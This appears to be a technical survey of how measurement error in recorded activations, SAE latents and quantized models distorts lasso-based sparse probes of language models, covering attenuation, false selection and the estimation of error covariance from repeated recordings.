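# Measurement error in lasso-based sparse probes: attenuation, false selection and errors-in-variables corrections

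## Sparse probes, the lasso and noisy covariates

A sparse probe is a linear model that predicts a label from only a few of a neural network's internal activations. Researchers fit such probes to language models to find where a network represents a property of a text, such as its language, its grammar or the truth of an answer. Many researchers use the lasso, a form of regression that Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. It sets most weights to exactly zero, leaving a short list of activations to inspect or switch off.

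Measurement error in the inputs distorts a regression. It shrinks the weights (attenuation) and can cause inputs whose true weight is zero to enter the model (false selection). Both problems affect sparse probes whenever the recorded activations are noisy versions of the quantities a researcher wants to study.

### Activations, neurons and a probe for French

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a long vector of numbers called activations. Each layer contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Here, a neuron is one coordinate of the MLP's activations just after the nonlinear function. Information passes between layers through the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer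 adds its output.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, reserve the word "neuron" for MLP coordinates because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which makes a single coordinate more likely to be meaningful by itself. Rotating the residual stream would leave the network's function largely unchanged, so there is less reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful. Many probing papers still call residual stream coordinates neurons. Other researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that expresses an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and probe the feature values, or SAE latents.

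To find neurons that signal French, Gurnee and colleagues ran parliamentary proceedings in nine European languages through the Pythia models, a family of open language models. They averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of a sequence and trained linear probes to predict from those averages whether the sequence was French. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, they found a single neuron that is active on French and nearly silent elsewhere, though it also fires on French names in texts that are not French. Fixing it at zero raised the model's prediction loss on French sequences by 8 percent on average and barely changed the loss on other languages. In a model with about 524,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2 percent.

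### How the lasso sets weights to zero

Suppose there are n texts and p neurons. Let y hold the labels, W the recorded activations (one row per text, one column per neuron) and b the weights. The lasso finds the b that minimises

(1/2n)‖y − Wb‖² + λ‖b‖₁

The first term is half the mean squared error. The second is the sum of the absolute weights times a number λ, which the researcher sets. Because λ is the same for every weight, a neuron with small activations is penalised more than one with large activations, since it needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Researchers therefore usually rescale the columns first. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026), a search for neurons that separate correct from incorrect reasoning, divides each neuron's activations by ten times their standard deviation.

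The case of a single neuron shows why the lasso sets some weights to exactly zero. If the neuron has mean zero and variance one, and z is its covariance with the label, then the objective for its weight b is, up to a constant, ½(z − b)² + λ|b|. Moving b a small distance d from zero in the direction of z lowers the error term by about |z|d and raises the penalty by λd. If |z| is no larger than λ, this doesn't lower the objective, so the weight stays at exactly zero. If |z| is larger, the weight has the sign of z and the size |z| − λ. With λ = 0.10, a covariance of 0.35 gives a weight of 0.25, and a covariance of 0.08 gives a weight of zero. The squared penalty of ridge regression (L2) has zero slope at b = 0, so a small enough step lowers the objective whenever z is nonzero, and weights are almost never exactly zero.

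With many neurons, the same comparison applies to each neuron's covariance with the residual, the part of the label that the fitted model doesn't explain. This covariance has absolute value λ and the same sign as the neuron's weight if the neuron is selected, and absolute value at most λ otherwise.

The penalty alone causes the drop from 0.35 to 0.25, since the data here are measured without error. Many researchers avoid this drop by using the lasso only to choose neurons and then refitting a probe on those neurons. Because most probing labels are yes-or-no, they usually replace squared error with the logistic loss, under which the L1 penalty (the sum of absolute weights) still sets some weights to zero.

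### Lasso selection in practice

Older work on language models combined the L1 and L2 penalties. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared the probe losses. They described L1 as isolating a few focused neurons, L2 as spreading weight over groups of correlated ones, and the elastic net as adding both penalties, λ₁‖b‖₁ + λ₂‖b‖², to get some of each effect. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, fitted an elastic-net probe to BERT, an early transformer model, ranked the coordinates of its layer outputs by absolute weight and retrained the probe on the highest-ranked ones. For part-of-speech tagging, 400 of the 9,984 coordinates gave 95.9 percent accuracy, compared with 96.0 percent for all of them.

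Gurnee and colleagues instead fixed the number of neurons in advance, using a k-sparse probe, which has at most k non-zero weights. Finding the best k neurons among thousands is a hard combinatorial problem, so they compared simpler ways to rank neurons, including the difference in a neuron's mean activation between the two classes and the size of its weight in an L1 probe. They reported F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. With one neuron, the mean difference scored slightly higher than the L1 ranking (0.832 against 0.818). With eight, the L1 ranking scored slightly higher (0.906 against 0.890), while eight random neurons scored 0.755.

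Recent studies tend to select coordinates with an L1 penalty and then refit the probe. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell ordinary sentences from copies with tokens inserted, deleted or shuffled. They concatenated the residual-stream activations of all layers, increased the L1 penalty until only 0.01 to 0.5 percent of the weights were nonzero, and refitted an L2 probe on the selected coordinates. About ten coordinates were enough for good performance on a standard grammar benchmark. Random sets of the same size also carried some signal, but the selected sets' advantage grew as the sets got smaller.

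Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looked for residual-stream coordinates that separate human-written from machine-written text. They ran the L1 probe on 15 different splits of the data and kept the coordinates it selected in at least 80 percent of the runs. Between 45 and 62 of the 9,216 coordinates met this threshold, depending on which model had written the text. Probes restricted to these coordinates reached accuracies of 86.5 to 97.2 percent, compared with 90.5 to 98.8 percent for probes that used all of them.

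### Predicting, estimating and naming

High accuracy from a short list looks like evidence that the list is right. Whether it is depends on what the probe is for.

Some researchers only want to predict the label. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, used L1 probes to find the layers that best predict sentiment, and used the penalty only to limit overfitting. They picked neurons by another method, so it didn't matter which neurons the L1 probe weighted. Other researchers want to estimate the weights, for instance to rank neurons by importance. They need estimates close to the true values overall, but a few tiny weights that should be zero do little harm.

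Naming neurons requires sign consistency, but prediction and estimation do not. Sign consistency means that, as the sample grows, the probability that every weight is correctly estimated as positive, negative or zero tends to one. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, fitted an L1 logistic probe to the contributions of individual neurons to their layer's output, with a label for whether the model's answer was a hallucination (a plausible falsehood). They called the neurons with positive weights, fewer than one in a thousand, "H-Neurons", and scaled those neurons' activations up and down to change the model's behaviour. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, likewise base their main analysis of a behaviour on the coordinates with positive weights and keep the negative ones for separate checks. In such studies, a wrong sign puts a neuron in the wrong group,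 and a false selection names a neuron that is irrelevant to the behaviour.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, show that a sparse probe can predict hallucinations well without selecting a stable set of neurons. They repeated the H-Neurons procedure, with stricter labels, on two models with 348,160 neurons each. For biomedical questions on Gemma 3 4B, a probe using eight neurons ranked a hallucinated answer above a faithful one 97 percent of the time. But across three question sets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and selected again, the neurons shared by two selections made up on average only 45 to 69 percent of all the neurons in either. The probes for biomedical questions and general web questions had no neurons in common,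 yet the web probe detected biomedical hallucinations well (a score of 0.81, where chance is 0.5). The test used only five resamples and one family of models, but its results are evidence against the idea that a single L1 fit identifies a unique set of hallucination neurons.

Accuracy is also a poor check on whether a probe has selected the right neurons, because random neurons can do almost as well. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues, a classifier using 100 random BERT neurons tagged parts of speech with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 96 percent for one using the 100 neurons that the lasso ranked highest.

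Fan and colleagues doubt that a concept has a single right set of neurons, since different sets can learn it. The statistical theory avoids this problem by defining the true weights β as those of the best linear predictor over the whole population of texts, and the relevant neurons as those whose true weight is not zero. The answer is then unique unless some neuron is an exact linear combination of others. Whether the network uses those neurons is a causal question, which requires interventions like the French ablation to answer.

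### When the lasso finds the right neurons

Assume for now that the recorded activations are exact. Let S be the set of relevant neurons and C the covariance matrix of the activations. C_SS is the block for the relevant neurons, and C_jS holds the covariances of an irrelevant neuron j with each of them.

Suppose the lasso has selected exactly S, with the right signs, in a large sample without noise in the labels. The penalty has still pulled the weights below their true values, by the amount λ C_SS⁻¹ sgn(β_S), where sgn(β_S) lists the signs of the true weights. That missing amount stays in the residual. An irrelevant neuron that correlates with the relevant ones picks some of it up, and its covariance with the residual is λ C_jS C_SS⁻¹ sgn(β_S). The neuron keeps its zero weight only if this is no larger than λ. Dividing by λ, and asking for a strict inequality so that there is some room for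 sampling error, gives the irrepresentable condition:

|C_jS C_SS⁻¹ sgn(β_S)| < 1 for every irrelevant neuron j

The condition concerns the coefficients from regressing an irrelevant neuron on the relevant ones. After flipping the sign of each coefficient whose neuron has a negative true weight, their sum must lie between −1 and 1. The lecture notes *The Lasso and beyond* state the same requirement as a bound on the largest entry, in absolute value, of a vector with one such sum per irrelevant neuron. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, proved that the condition is, apart from a technicality, both necessary and sufficient for consistent selection. Because the condition does not involve λ, tuning the penalty cannot fix a violation, and neither can more data.

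Suppose one relevant neuron responds to French function words and another to accented letters, the two are uncorrelated, and both have positive weights. A third neuron has a true weight of zero but correlates at 0.6 with each. Its total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the lasso will select it however many texts the researcher collects. At correlations of 0.4, the total is 0.8 and the lasso leaves the neuron out. The lasso would also leave it out with correlations of 0.6 if one of the two relevant weights were negative, because the total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

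So the high correlations that Cavus and colleagues report are a warning, but they do not by themselves prove a violation. With a single relevant neuron and standardised activations, even a correlation of 0.95 satisfies the condition. The condition can fail when several relevant neurons are correlated with the same irrelevant one. A researcher cannot check this directly, because the formula requires S, which the probe is supposed to find.

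The lasso also selects a relevant neuron only if its weight is large enough. The penalty sets to zero any weight smaller in magnitude than the matching entry of λ C_SS⁻¹ sgn(β_S), which has magnitude λ when the neurons are uncorrelated and standardised. Some of the p irrelevant neurons will correlate with the label by chance, and λ has to be about σ√(2 ln p / n) to exclude them, where σ is the standard deviation of the part of the label that no neuron explains.

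One layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons. With 20,000 texts and σ = 1, the selection threshold is about 0.03. The lasso will usually miss a neuron with a true weight of 0.02, and will select one right at the threshold about half the time. Halving the threshold takes four times as many texts. Searching all 34 layers at once raises it only to about 0.036, because it depends on the number of neurons, p, through a logarithm. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, proved a related limit on sample size. For a broad class of Gaussian data, the probability that the lasso recovers the right set tends to one above a certain number of observations and to zero below another. In the simplest case, the two numbers are the same.

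### Noisy covariates and the reliability ratio

All of this concerns a probe that receives the true covariates X. Write the recorded ones as

W = X + U

where U is the error. It is fair to ask whether U exists at all. Gurnee and colleagues count it among the attractions of studying artificial networks that one can observe them with "measurement precision equal to floating point machine precision". That is right if the question concerns one neuron's activation on one token in one run. Many questions are broader. Their own French probe worked on averages over a stretch of text, and a researcher may want to know how a neuron responds to a whole document of which the probe has received only a part.

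The reliability ratio, Var(X)/Var(W), measures how much this matters for a given neuron. It is the share of the recorded variance that comes from the true covariate. If the error is classical, meaning uncorrelated with the true value rather than with the recorded value (Berkson error), the ratio equals Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(U)).

Suppose the true covariate is a neuron's average activation over a long document, but the probe receives the average over 16 randomly drawn tokens. The document averages have variance 0.04, and single tokens vary around their document's average with variance 0.64. The 16-token average then has error variance 0.64/16 = 0.04, so the reliability ratio is 0.04/0.08 = 0.5. Half of the variance in the probe's input is noise, and in a least-squares probe with only this neuron, the weight would shrink by half. With 64 tokens per document, the ratio rises to 0.8.

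The output of a naive lasso, fitted to W as if it were X, does not show any of these problems. The lasso still returns a list of neurons, and its accuracy may look fine. But the irrepresentable condition and the minimum weight above are stated for X, and the probe has only W. Anyone who wants to name ten neurons from the list, or switch them off, needs to know which of them can be trusted when W is noisy.

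## Which errors in an activation count as measurement error

There is a good case that sparse probes have no measurement error. A program copies activations from memory, so no measuring instrument can introduce error. Gurnee and colleagues, who make the point about machine precision, add that researchers can observe the whole network and run any counterfactual experiment. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, corrects astronomical models for noisy inputs, but describes input noise as negligible in computer vision and language processing, the fields where neural networks developed. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that with 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size (the number of texts a model processes together) left at least 99.9 percent of two models' residual-stream prompt activations identical to the last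 bit.

Correcting for noise in activations can make a probe's predictions worse. If a monitoring probe will receive the same kind of noisy activations in use as in training, the best linear predictor of the label from W is the regression on W, with its shrunken weights. Replacing those weights with the weights for X would increase the prediction error.

These arguments are right for any question about the recorded numbers themselves, such as which recorded activations predict the label. In that case W is X and there is nothing to correct. Other questions concern something the recording only approximates. A researcher may record activations from a low-precision copy of a model but want conclusions about the full-precision one. The probe may receive only a sample of each document, as in the 16-token example. Or the question may be about an underlying feature, such as whether a text mentions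 Asia, which neurons and SAE latents only estimate.

Medical statisticians often face the same situation. In *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA*, Muff, Riebler and colleagues (2013) analysed heart disease in 641 men, with blood pressure as a covariate. They wanted to use each man's long-term blood pressure but had only two readings per man. Even a perfect instrument would have left an error, because blood pressure varies from day to day. Treating the mean of the two readings as exact gave blood pressure a weight of 1.66, and allowing for the error raised it to 1.89, though both estimates were imprecise.

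### Classical and Berkson error

In classical error, the recorded value W scatters around the true value X, so W = X + U, where U is uncorrelated with X. In Berkson error, X scatters around W, so X = W + U, where U is uncorrelated with W. Berkson error is common in experiments. In another dataset that Muff and colleagues analysed, ecologists grew seedlings at three target light levels and recorded the target as the covariate, but the true covariate, the light the plants received, differed between the 15 shadehouses.

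Take a single neuron, with every variable centred at zero, and let the label be y = βX + ε. The least-squares weight on the recorded covariate is Cov(W, y)/Var(W). If ε is uncorrelated with both X and U, this gives:

Classical: Cov(X + U, βX + ε)/Var(W) = β Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(U))

Berkson: Cov(W, βW + βU + ε)/Var(W) = β Var(W)/Var(W) = β

Classical error adds variance to W but no covariance with the label, so the weight shrinks by the reliability ratio. Berkson error does not change the weight but makes the label harder to predict. In both cases, the fitted weight is β multiplied by the factor Cov(W, X)/Var(W). The same formula holds for errors of neither kind, but the factor can then be above or below one.

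The algebra also requires the error to be non-differential, meaning that W does not help to predict the label once X is known. This assumption fails if someone fits a probe to full-precision activations, W, but wants the weights for a copy of the model served at low precision. The true covariate is then the noisier one, X = W + U, which looks like Berkson error. But the label is a property of the text, and the rounding noise U carries no information about it. The right weight for X is therefore smaller than the weight for W, and the fitted weight is too large.

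The table classifies the main sources of error for a stated true covariate. If the researcher is asking about the recorded value instead, none of them counts as measurement error.

| Source of error | True covariate | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding in the model's arithmetic, including batch effects | Activation in exact arithmetic | Roughly classical |
| Low-bit weights | Activation of the full-precision model | Depends on X |
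| Storage in fine, even steps | Activation before storage | Roughly classical |
| Storage in coarse steps | Activation before storage | Depends on X |
| Storage as bin averages | Activation before storage | Berkson, for a single neuron |
| Average over randomly drawn tokens | Average over the document | Classical |
| One sampled answer | Average over possible answers | Classical if the label belongs to the prompt |
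| SAE latent | Strength of an underlying feature | Depends on X and on other features |

### Rounding, low-bit weights and storage

Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Graphics processors often change that order with the batch size. Khatri tested whether the resulting error drifts in one direction as the batch size grows. In all 224 comparisons at 16-bit precision, the activations at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16 were about equally far from one another, as they would be if each batch size produced its own independent rounding noise. If the error drifted in one direction, the distance from 4 to 16 would be the sum of the distances from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 16.

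That supports treating batch effects as classical error. Rounding errors are larger for larger activations, but they remain uncorrelated with X as long as they average to zero at every value of X. However, when Khatri ran Gemma 3 4B in float16, some values overflowed, meaning they exceeded the largest number the format can hold, and every activation recorded from the middle layer onward was undefined. Such data can only be discarded.

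Low-bit weights cause a systematic error rather than random noise. Suppose the input to a neuron's nonlinear function is w·h, where h is the vector entering the layer and w holds the neuron's weights. Rounding the weights to w + δ adds δ·h to this input. Because δ is the same for every text, rerunning a text reproduces the same error. The covariance of δ·h with w·h is δᵀC_h w, where C_h is the covariance matrix of h. For a particular neuron, this covariance is generally not zero, and collecting more texts does not remove it.

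Researchers also round activations when they store them. If the rounding steps are evenly spaced and small compared with the spread of the values, the error is roughly classical. *Sample variance of rounded variables* (2021) shows that the variance of the rounded values is then the true variance plus the variance of the rounding error, which has a standard deviation of about 0.29 of a step.

Coarse steps break this rule, especially for neuron activations, where a few values are very large and most are close to zero. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, studied four-bit rounding in which the largest value in a token's vector sets the step size. Any value smaller than half a step becomes zero, so its error is exactly −X. This happened to 93 to 98 percent of the MLP's neuron activations, which are the inputs to its second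 matrix.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested whether rounding error acts like noise by rounding the residual stream at one layer, then repeating the test with the sign of every error flipped at random. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only about 16 percent as much with the random signs as with the real errors. Rotating the vectors before rounding spreads out the large values and makes the error more like noise, though some structure remains. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the average is correct, makes the error classical, but it roughly doubles the error variance and harmed every model they tried it on. For stored activations, the extra variance may be worth accepting if the researcher plans to use a correction that assumes classical error.

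The type of error also depends on which value the file stores for each bin. Suppose a neuron's activations follow a standard normal distribution and are stored in bins of width 1. If the file stores the midpoint of each bin, the stored values have a variance of 1 + 1/12 = 1.083, and the weight shrinks to 0.92 of its true value. If it stores the average activation in each bin, as in k-means quantization, the stored values have a variance of about 0.92, below the true variance of 1. The error is then Berkson, and the weight does not shrink.

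Epidemiologists see the same effect when they assign group averages to individuals. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a study that gave people without a radon measurement the average for their area. If the averages are exact and exposure varies equally within every area, the error is purely Berkson and does not bias the slope. A researcher who stores bin averages therefore needs to compute them on the same kind of text the probe uses. Even then, the result holds exactly only for one neuron at a time. If two neurons are correlated, the stored value of the first helps predict where the second falls within its bin, so the error in the second correlates with the stored value of the first.

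### Averages over tokens and sampled answers

If the true covariate is a neuron's average over a document and the probe receives its average over randomly drawn tokens, the error is classical, because the sampled average is correct in expectation whatever the document's average is. This holds even if the errors are larger for some documents than for others. However, the errors are correlated across neurons because every neuron's average uses the same tokens. A sample with unusually many names shifts the averages of all the neurons that respond to names, so the error covariance matrix has nonzero off-diagonal entries.

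Many pipelines keep the first few hundred tokens of each document instead of drawing tokens at random. Openings differ from the rest of a document because they contain titles, dates and greetings, so the resulting error doesn't average to zero and may depend on the type of document. Gurnee and colleagues mention the maximum as an alternative to the mean for summarising a stretch of text. The maximum over part of a document is never larger than the maximum over all of it, so this error is never positive. It therefore cannot average to zero, as classical error must, unless it is always zero.

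The opposite mismatch gives Berkson error. If the label describes a paragraph but the probe receives the average activation for the whole document, the true paragraph averages scatter around the document average, as individual radon exposures scatter around an area's average.

A language model can give many different answers to the same prompt, so activations read from a generated answer vary with the answer sampled. Suppose the true covariate is the average activation over all the answers the model might give. The activation from one sampled answer then has classical error if the label describes the prompt, such as its topic. If the label instead marks whether that particular answer contains a falsehood, the variation between answers helps to predict the label, so the error is differential. In that case, the activation on that answer is usually a better choice of covariate than the average.

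Rounding can cause this kind of variation even when the model always picks the most probable token. A tiny change in the activations occasionally changes which token is most probable, and the model then continues with a different text. In Khatri's bfloat16 experiments, changing the batch size caused a quarter of the texts to diverge by the twentieth generated token. The noise on a fixed text therefore needs to be treated separately from the effect of a changed text.

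### SAE latents as estimates of features

Researchers usually hope that each SAE latent equals the strength of one feature the model uses. On that view, the latents are estimated covariates, which statisticians have dealt with before. In *Covariate Selection for Joint Latent Space Modeling of Sparse Network Data*, Crenshaw, Zhang and Onnela (2026) estimate people's positions in an abstract social space from their network ties, then predict their attributes from those positions with a group lasso, which keeps or drops weights in groups. They model each estimated position as the true position plus an error, and add a second penalty to allow for that error. Their theory relies on the error shrinking as the social network grows. Collecting more texts for a probe, however, does not reduce the errors in a fixed SAE.

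Those errors also depend on the true values. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* warns that an error of this type can bias an estimate in any direction. A simple case is shrinkage in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard training objective as the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents' absolute values. If one feature is active with strength a, and the SAE has learned its direction exactly, the latent value z that minimises (a − z)² + λz is a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2.

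With λ = 2, a feature of strength 5 gives a latent value of 4, while an absent feature correctly gives zero. If the feature is always either absent or at strength 5, then W = 0.8X, and the error inflates the probe's weight to 1/0.8 = 1.25 times its true value. Rescaling the column to unit variance fixes this example, but not cases where the strength varies, because weak firings lose a larger share of their value than strong ones. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latents, have no L1 penalty and so avoid this cause of shrinkage.

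SAEs also miss some feature firings and add false ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested several SAE designs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. It scored each latent on how well it indicated whether its closest feature was active. The best design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained directly on the activations averaged 0.97 for the 4,096 most frequent features. When more latents could fire at once, the SAEs caught more true firings but also added more false ones. F1 fell when feature strengths varied more, because weak firings became hard to tell from interference.

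For a feature that is either on or off, such errors are never classical, because the latent's error can only be negative when the feature is on and positive when it is off. If the feature is on in a share p of tokens and the latent in a share q, the factor Cov(W, X)/Var(W) is (precision − p)/(1 − q), where precision is the share of the latent's firings that are correct. For a rare feature, this is close to the precision alone. If a feature is present in 1 percent of tokens and its latent never fires wrongly but misses half of the true firings, the factor is 0.995, so the latent's weight barely changes. The missed firings still matter for selection, because the probe can recover them from any other latent that is active on the same tokens.

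Feature absorption causes false selection systematically. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of India and Asia. Every mention of India is also a mention of Asia, so firing both latents is redundant, and training for sparsity favours one latent for India and another for Asia except India. Suppose the label is whether a text mentions Asia. The true weights are one for the Asia feature and zero for the India feature. But the recorded Asia latent is the Asia feature minus the India feature, so the best probe gives both latents a weight of one. The probe therefore selects India, whose true weight is zero, even when there is no random noise, and collecting more texts doesn't correct the error.

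To find absorption, researchers look for inputs where a feature's main latents fail but an ordinary probe still classifies correctly. They then check whether another latent is active there and contributes along the probe's direction. The trade-off can also go the other way, with a general latent replacing specific ones. *HiPACE* (2026) models k related concepts that are active together, each with a shared component and its own component of size α. Using one shared latent gives a lower loss than using specific ones when the sparsity penalty exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With three active concepts and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Absorption in this model results from the relation between the concepts and the sparsity penalty, so there is no reason for it to average out over texts.

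An SAE may lack a matching latent for many features. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others, and trained SAEs with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. Three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them frequent, although the reconstructions explained about 71 percent of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. On real language models, SAEs with some of their parts frozen at random values scored almost as well in sparse probing as fully trained ones (0.69 against 0.72). A good probe score is therefore weak evidence that the SAE's latents measure the network's features.

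Retraining an SAE from a different random starting point, or seed, can produce very different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features across seeds. Several seeds count as repeated measurements, like the two blood pressure readings, only if they measure a common X with independent errors. If every seed absorbs India in the same way, the latents will agree even though they are all wrong.

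When seeds disagree, their activations may not measure a single true X either. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that unstable features often reflect a small subspace that every seed recovers but divides into latents differently. The individual latents in such a subspace then have no definite true value. Somewhat reassuringly, the study also found that the stable features carry most of the signal for reconstruction and prediction.

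### Interference between superposed features

Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Suppose feature i has strength c_i and its direction is the unit vector d_i. Projecting the activation vector onto d_i gives c_i + Σ c_k(d_i·d_k), summed over all the other features k. This sum is interference. It could be treated as the measurement error U, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it superposition noise.

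For a probe on neurons, interference is better treated as part of what the network computes. Rerunning the text gives exactly the same interference, and later layers receive the neuron's whole value, so subtracting the interference would give an activation that never occurs in the network. Interference is also correlated with the feature of interest. Gurnee and colleagues note that toy models mostly avoid overlap between features that tend to occur together, but tolerate it between features that rarely do. The interference then comes mainly from texts where the feature of interest is absent, so the correlation is negative.

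They give the example of a neuron that is active for both a feature of Python code and a feature of romance novels. Suppose a second neuron is active only for the romance feature, and the label is whether the Python feature is present. The best probe gives the first neuron a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1, which cancels the interference. Selecting the second neuron is correct if the goal is to find neurons that predict the label, but not if the goal is to find neurons that represent Python. An error covariance for random noise would not remove it in either case. A researcher can address this by including romance novels among the texts without the Python feature and checking what each selected neuron responds to.

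### Lassos fitted to ablation masks

Several attribution methods fit a lasso, or a similar sparse model, to data that look like a probe's but have no error in the covariates. LIME explains a single prediction by deleting random parts of the input, such as words or image regions, and recording how the output changes. ContextCite deletes random sentences from a language model's context and records how probable the original response remains. Datamodels predict a model's output on one test example from the training examples used to train it, and are fit using many models trained on random subsets of the data. In each case, a row of the covariate matrix is a mask of ones and zeros showing what the experimenter kept and removed.

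The experimenter chose the masks and knows them exactly, so W = X and the noise is in the response. This noise arises because training is partly random, so two models trained on the same subset give different outputs, and because a sum of separate effects fits only approximately when the deleted parts interact. Ting explains that errors in the response are less harmful because they scatter the predictions without biasing the weights, while errors in the covariates bias the weights at any sample size. More masks therefore reduce the effect of random noise in a method like ContextCite, which doesn't need a correction for noisy covariates.

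Random masks also help with selection. If the experimenter removes each part independently, the columns are correlated only by chance, so every sum in the irrepresentable condition is close to zero and the condition holds easily. The experimenter can do the same with neurons by switching off random subsets and fitting a lasso to the change in the model's output. This avoids both measurement error and correlated covariates, but it estimates the neurons' causal effects on the output, which a probe does not.

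## Measuring the noise in recorded activations

Most corrections for noisy covariates need the error covariance Σ_U as an input. The diagonal of this p × p matrix holds each neuron's error variance, and the other entries hold the covariances between different neurons' errors. Nghiem and Potgieter (2018), in *Simulation-Selection-Extrapolation*, develop their correction for a known Σ_U, but note that researchers can often estimate it from repeated measurements. Repeated measurements are easier to get from language models than from patients, because rerunning a text takes little compute and the text does not change between runs.

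### Recording the same texts twice

Suppose a researcher records each text twice, giving W₁ = X + U₁ and W₂ = X + U₂. The difference D = W₁ − W₂ equals U₁ − U₂, since the true value X cancels. If the two errors are independent and have the same covariance matrix, the covariance of D is 2Σ_U. Half the covariance of the differences therefore estimates the error covariance:

Σ̂_U = (1/2n) Σ DᵢDᵢᵀ

The sum runs over the n texts, and Dᵢ is the vector of differences for text i, with one entry per neuron. Loh and Wainwright (2012), in *High-Dimensional Regression with Noisy and Missing Data*, give a general formula for any number of recordings per text. It sums the squares and products of each recording's deviations from its text's mean, then divides by the number of recordings minus the number of texts. With two recordings per text, each deviation is plus or minus D/2, and the formula reduces to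 the one above. A text with only one recording adds nothing to the sum or the divisor, so only a random subset of the texts needs repeat recordings.

A neuron's reliability ratio is one minus the ratio of its error variance to its recorded variance. If the differences between a neuron's two recordings have variance 0.10, its error variance is half that, 0.05. If its recorded values have variance 0.25 across texts, its reliability ratio is 1 − 0.05/0.25 = 0.8. The correlation between the two recordings estimates the same number, because the recordings share only X.

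Averaging the two recordings halves the error covariance of the probe's input. In the example, averaging lowers the error variance to 0.025 and raises the reliability ratio to 0.2/0.225, or 0.89. A common mistake would be to train on the means but correct for the noise of a single recording, which overcorrects.

Reliability also depends on the texts. Suppose the neuron in the example responds to French, and the 0.25 came from a mixture of languages. On English texts alone, its true values might have a variance of only 0.02. With the same error variance of 0.05, its reliability would be 0.02/0.07, or 0.29. A researcher should compute reliability on the texts that the probe will use, even when an error covariance measured elsewhere can be reused.

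The individual variances can be estimated from few repeated texts. If the errors are normally distributed, the standard error of an estimated error variance is about √(2/n) of its value, which is 4.5 percent with 1,000 repeated texts. Neurons that rarely fire need more, since only a handful of the texts provide information about them. The full matrix is harder to estimate. For the 10,240 neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, it has about 52 million distinct entries, and an estimate from 1,000 difference vectors has a rank of at most 1,000. An estimated matrix can still be good enough, because Loh and Wainwright proved that their bound on the total error in a corrected lasso's weights still holds when the researcher estimates Σ_U from as many independent draws of the noise as there are texts. A difference vector divided by √2 is such a draw. The bound does not guarantee that the lasso selects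 the right neurons.

### Choosing what to vary

Running the same script twice on the same machine often gives identical activations, so the formula gives an error covariance of zero. That result correctly describes the script's repeatability, but few people fitting a probe are trying to measure that. To estimate measurement error, the two recordings have to differ in whatever makes the recorded value deviate from the true covariate.

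Measuring rounding error means varying the things that change the order of additions. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, whose exact sum is 1.0043. Just above 1, the bfloat16 format can store only multiples of 1/128. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again.

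The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends on the processor model, the number of processors sharing the work and the batch size. Yuan and colleagues ran language models under all 12 combinations of two processor types, two processor counts and three batch sizes. Even with the most probable token chosen every time, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the 12 settings of 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

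Their grid is a good template for repeated recordings. For each text, the researcher draws two settings at random from those the model might run under, so the errors in the two recordings have equal variance. If the first recording always used one processor type and the second always used another, the processors might add different amounts of noise, and half the covariance of the differences between recordings would give only the average of the two noise covariances.

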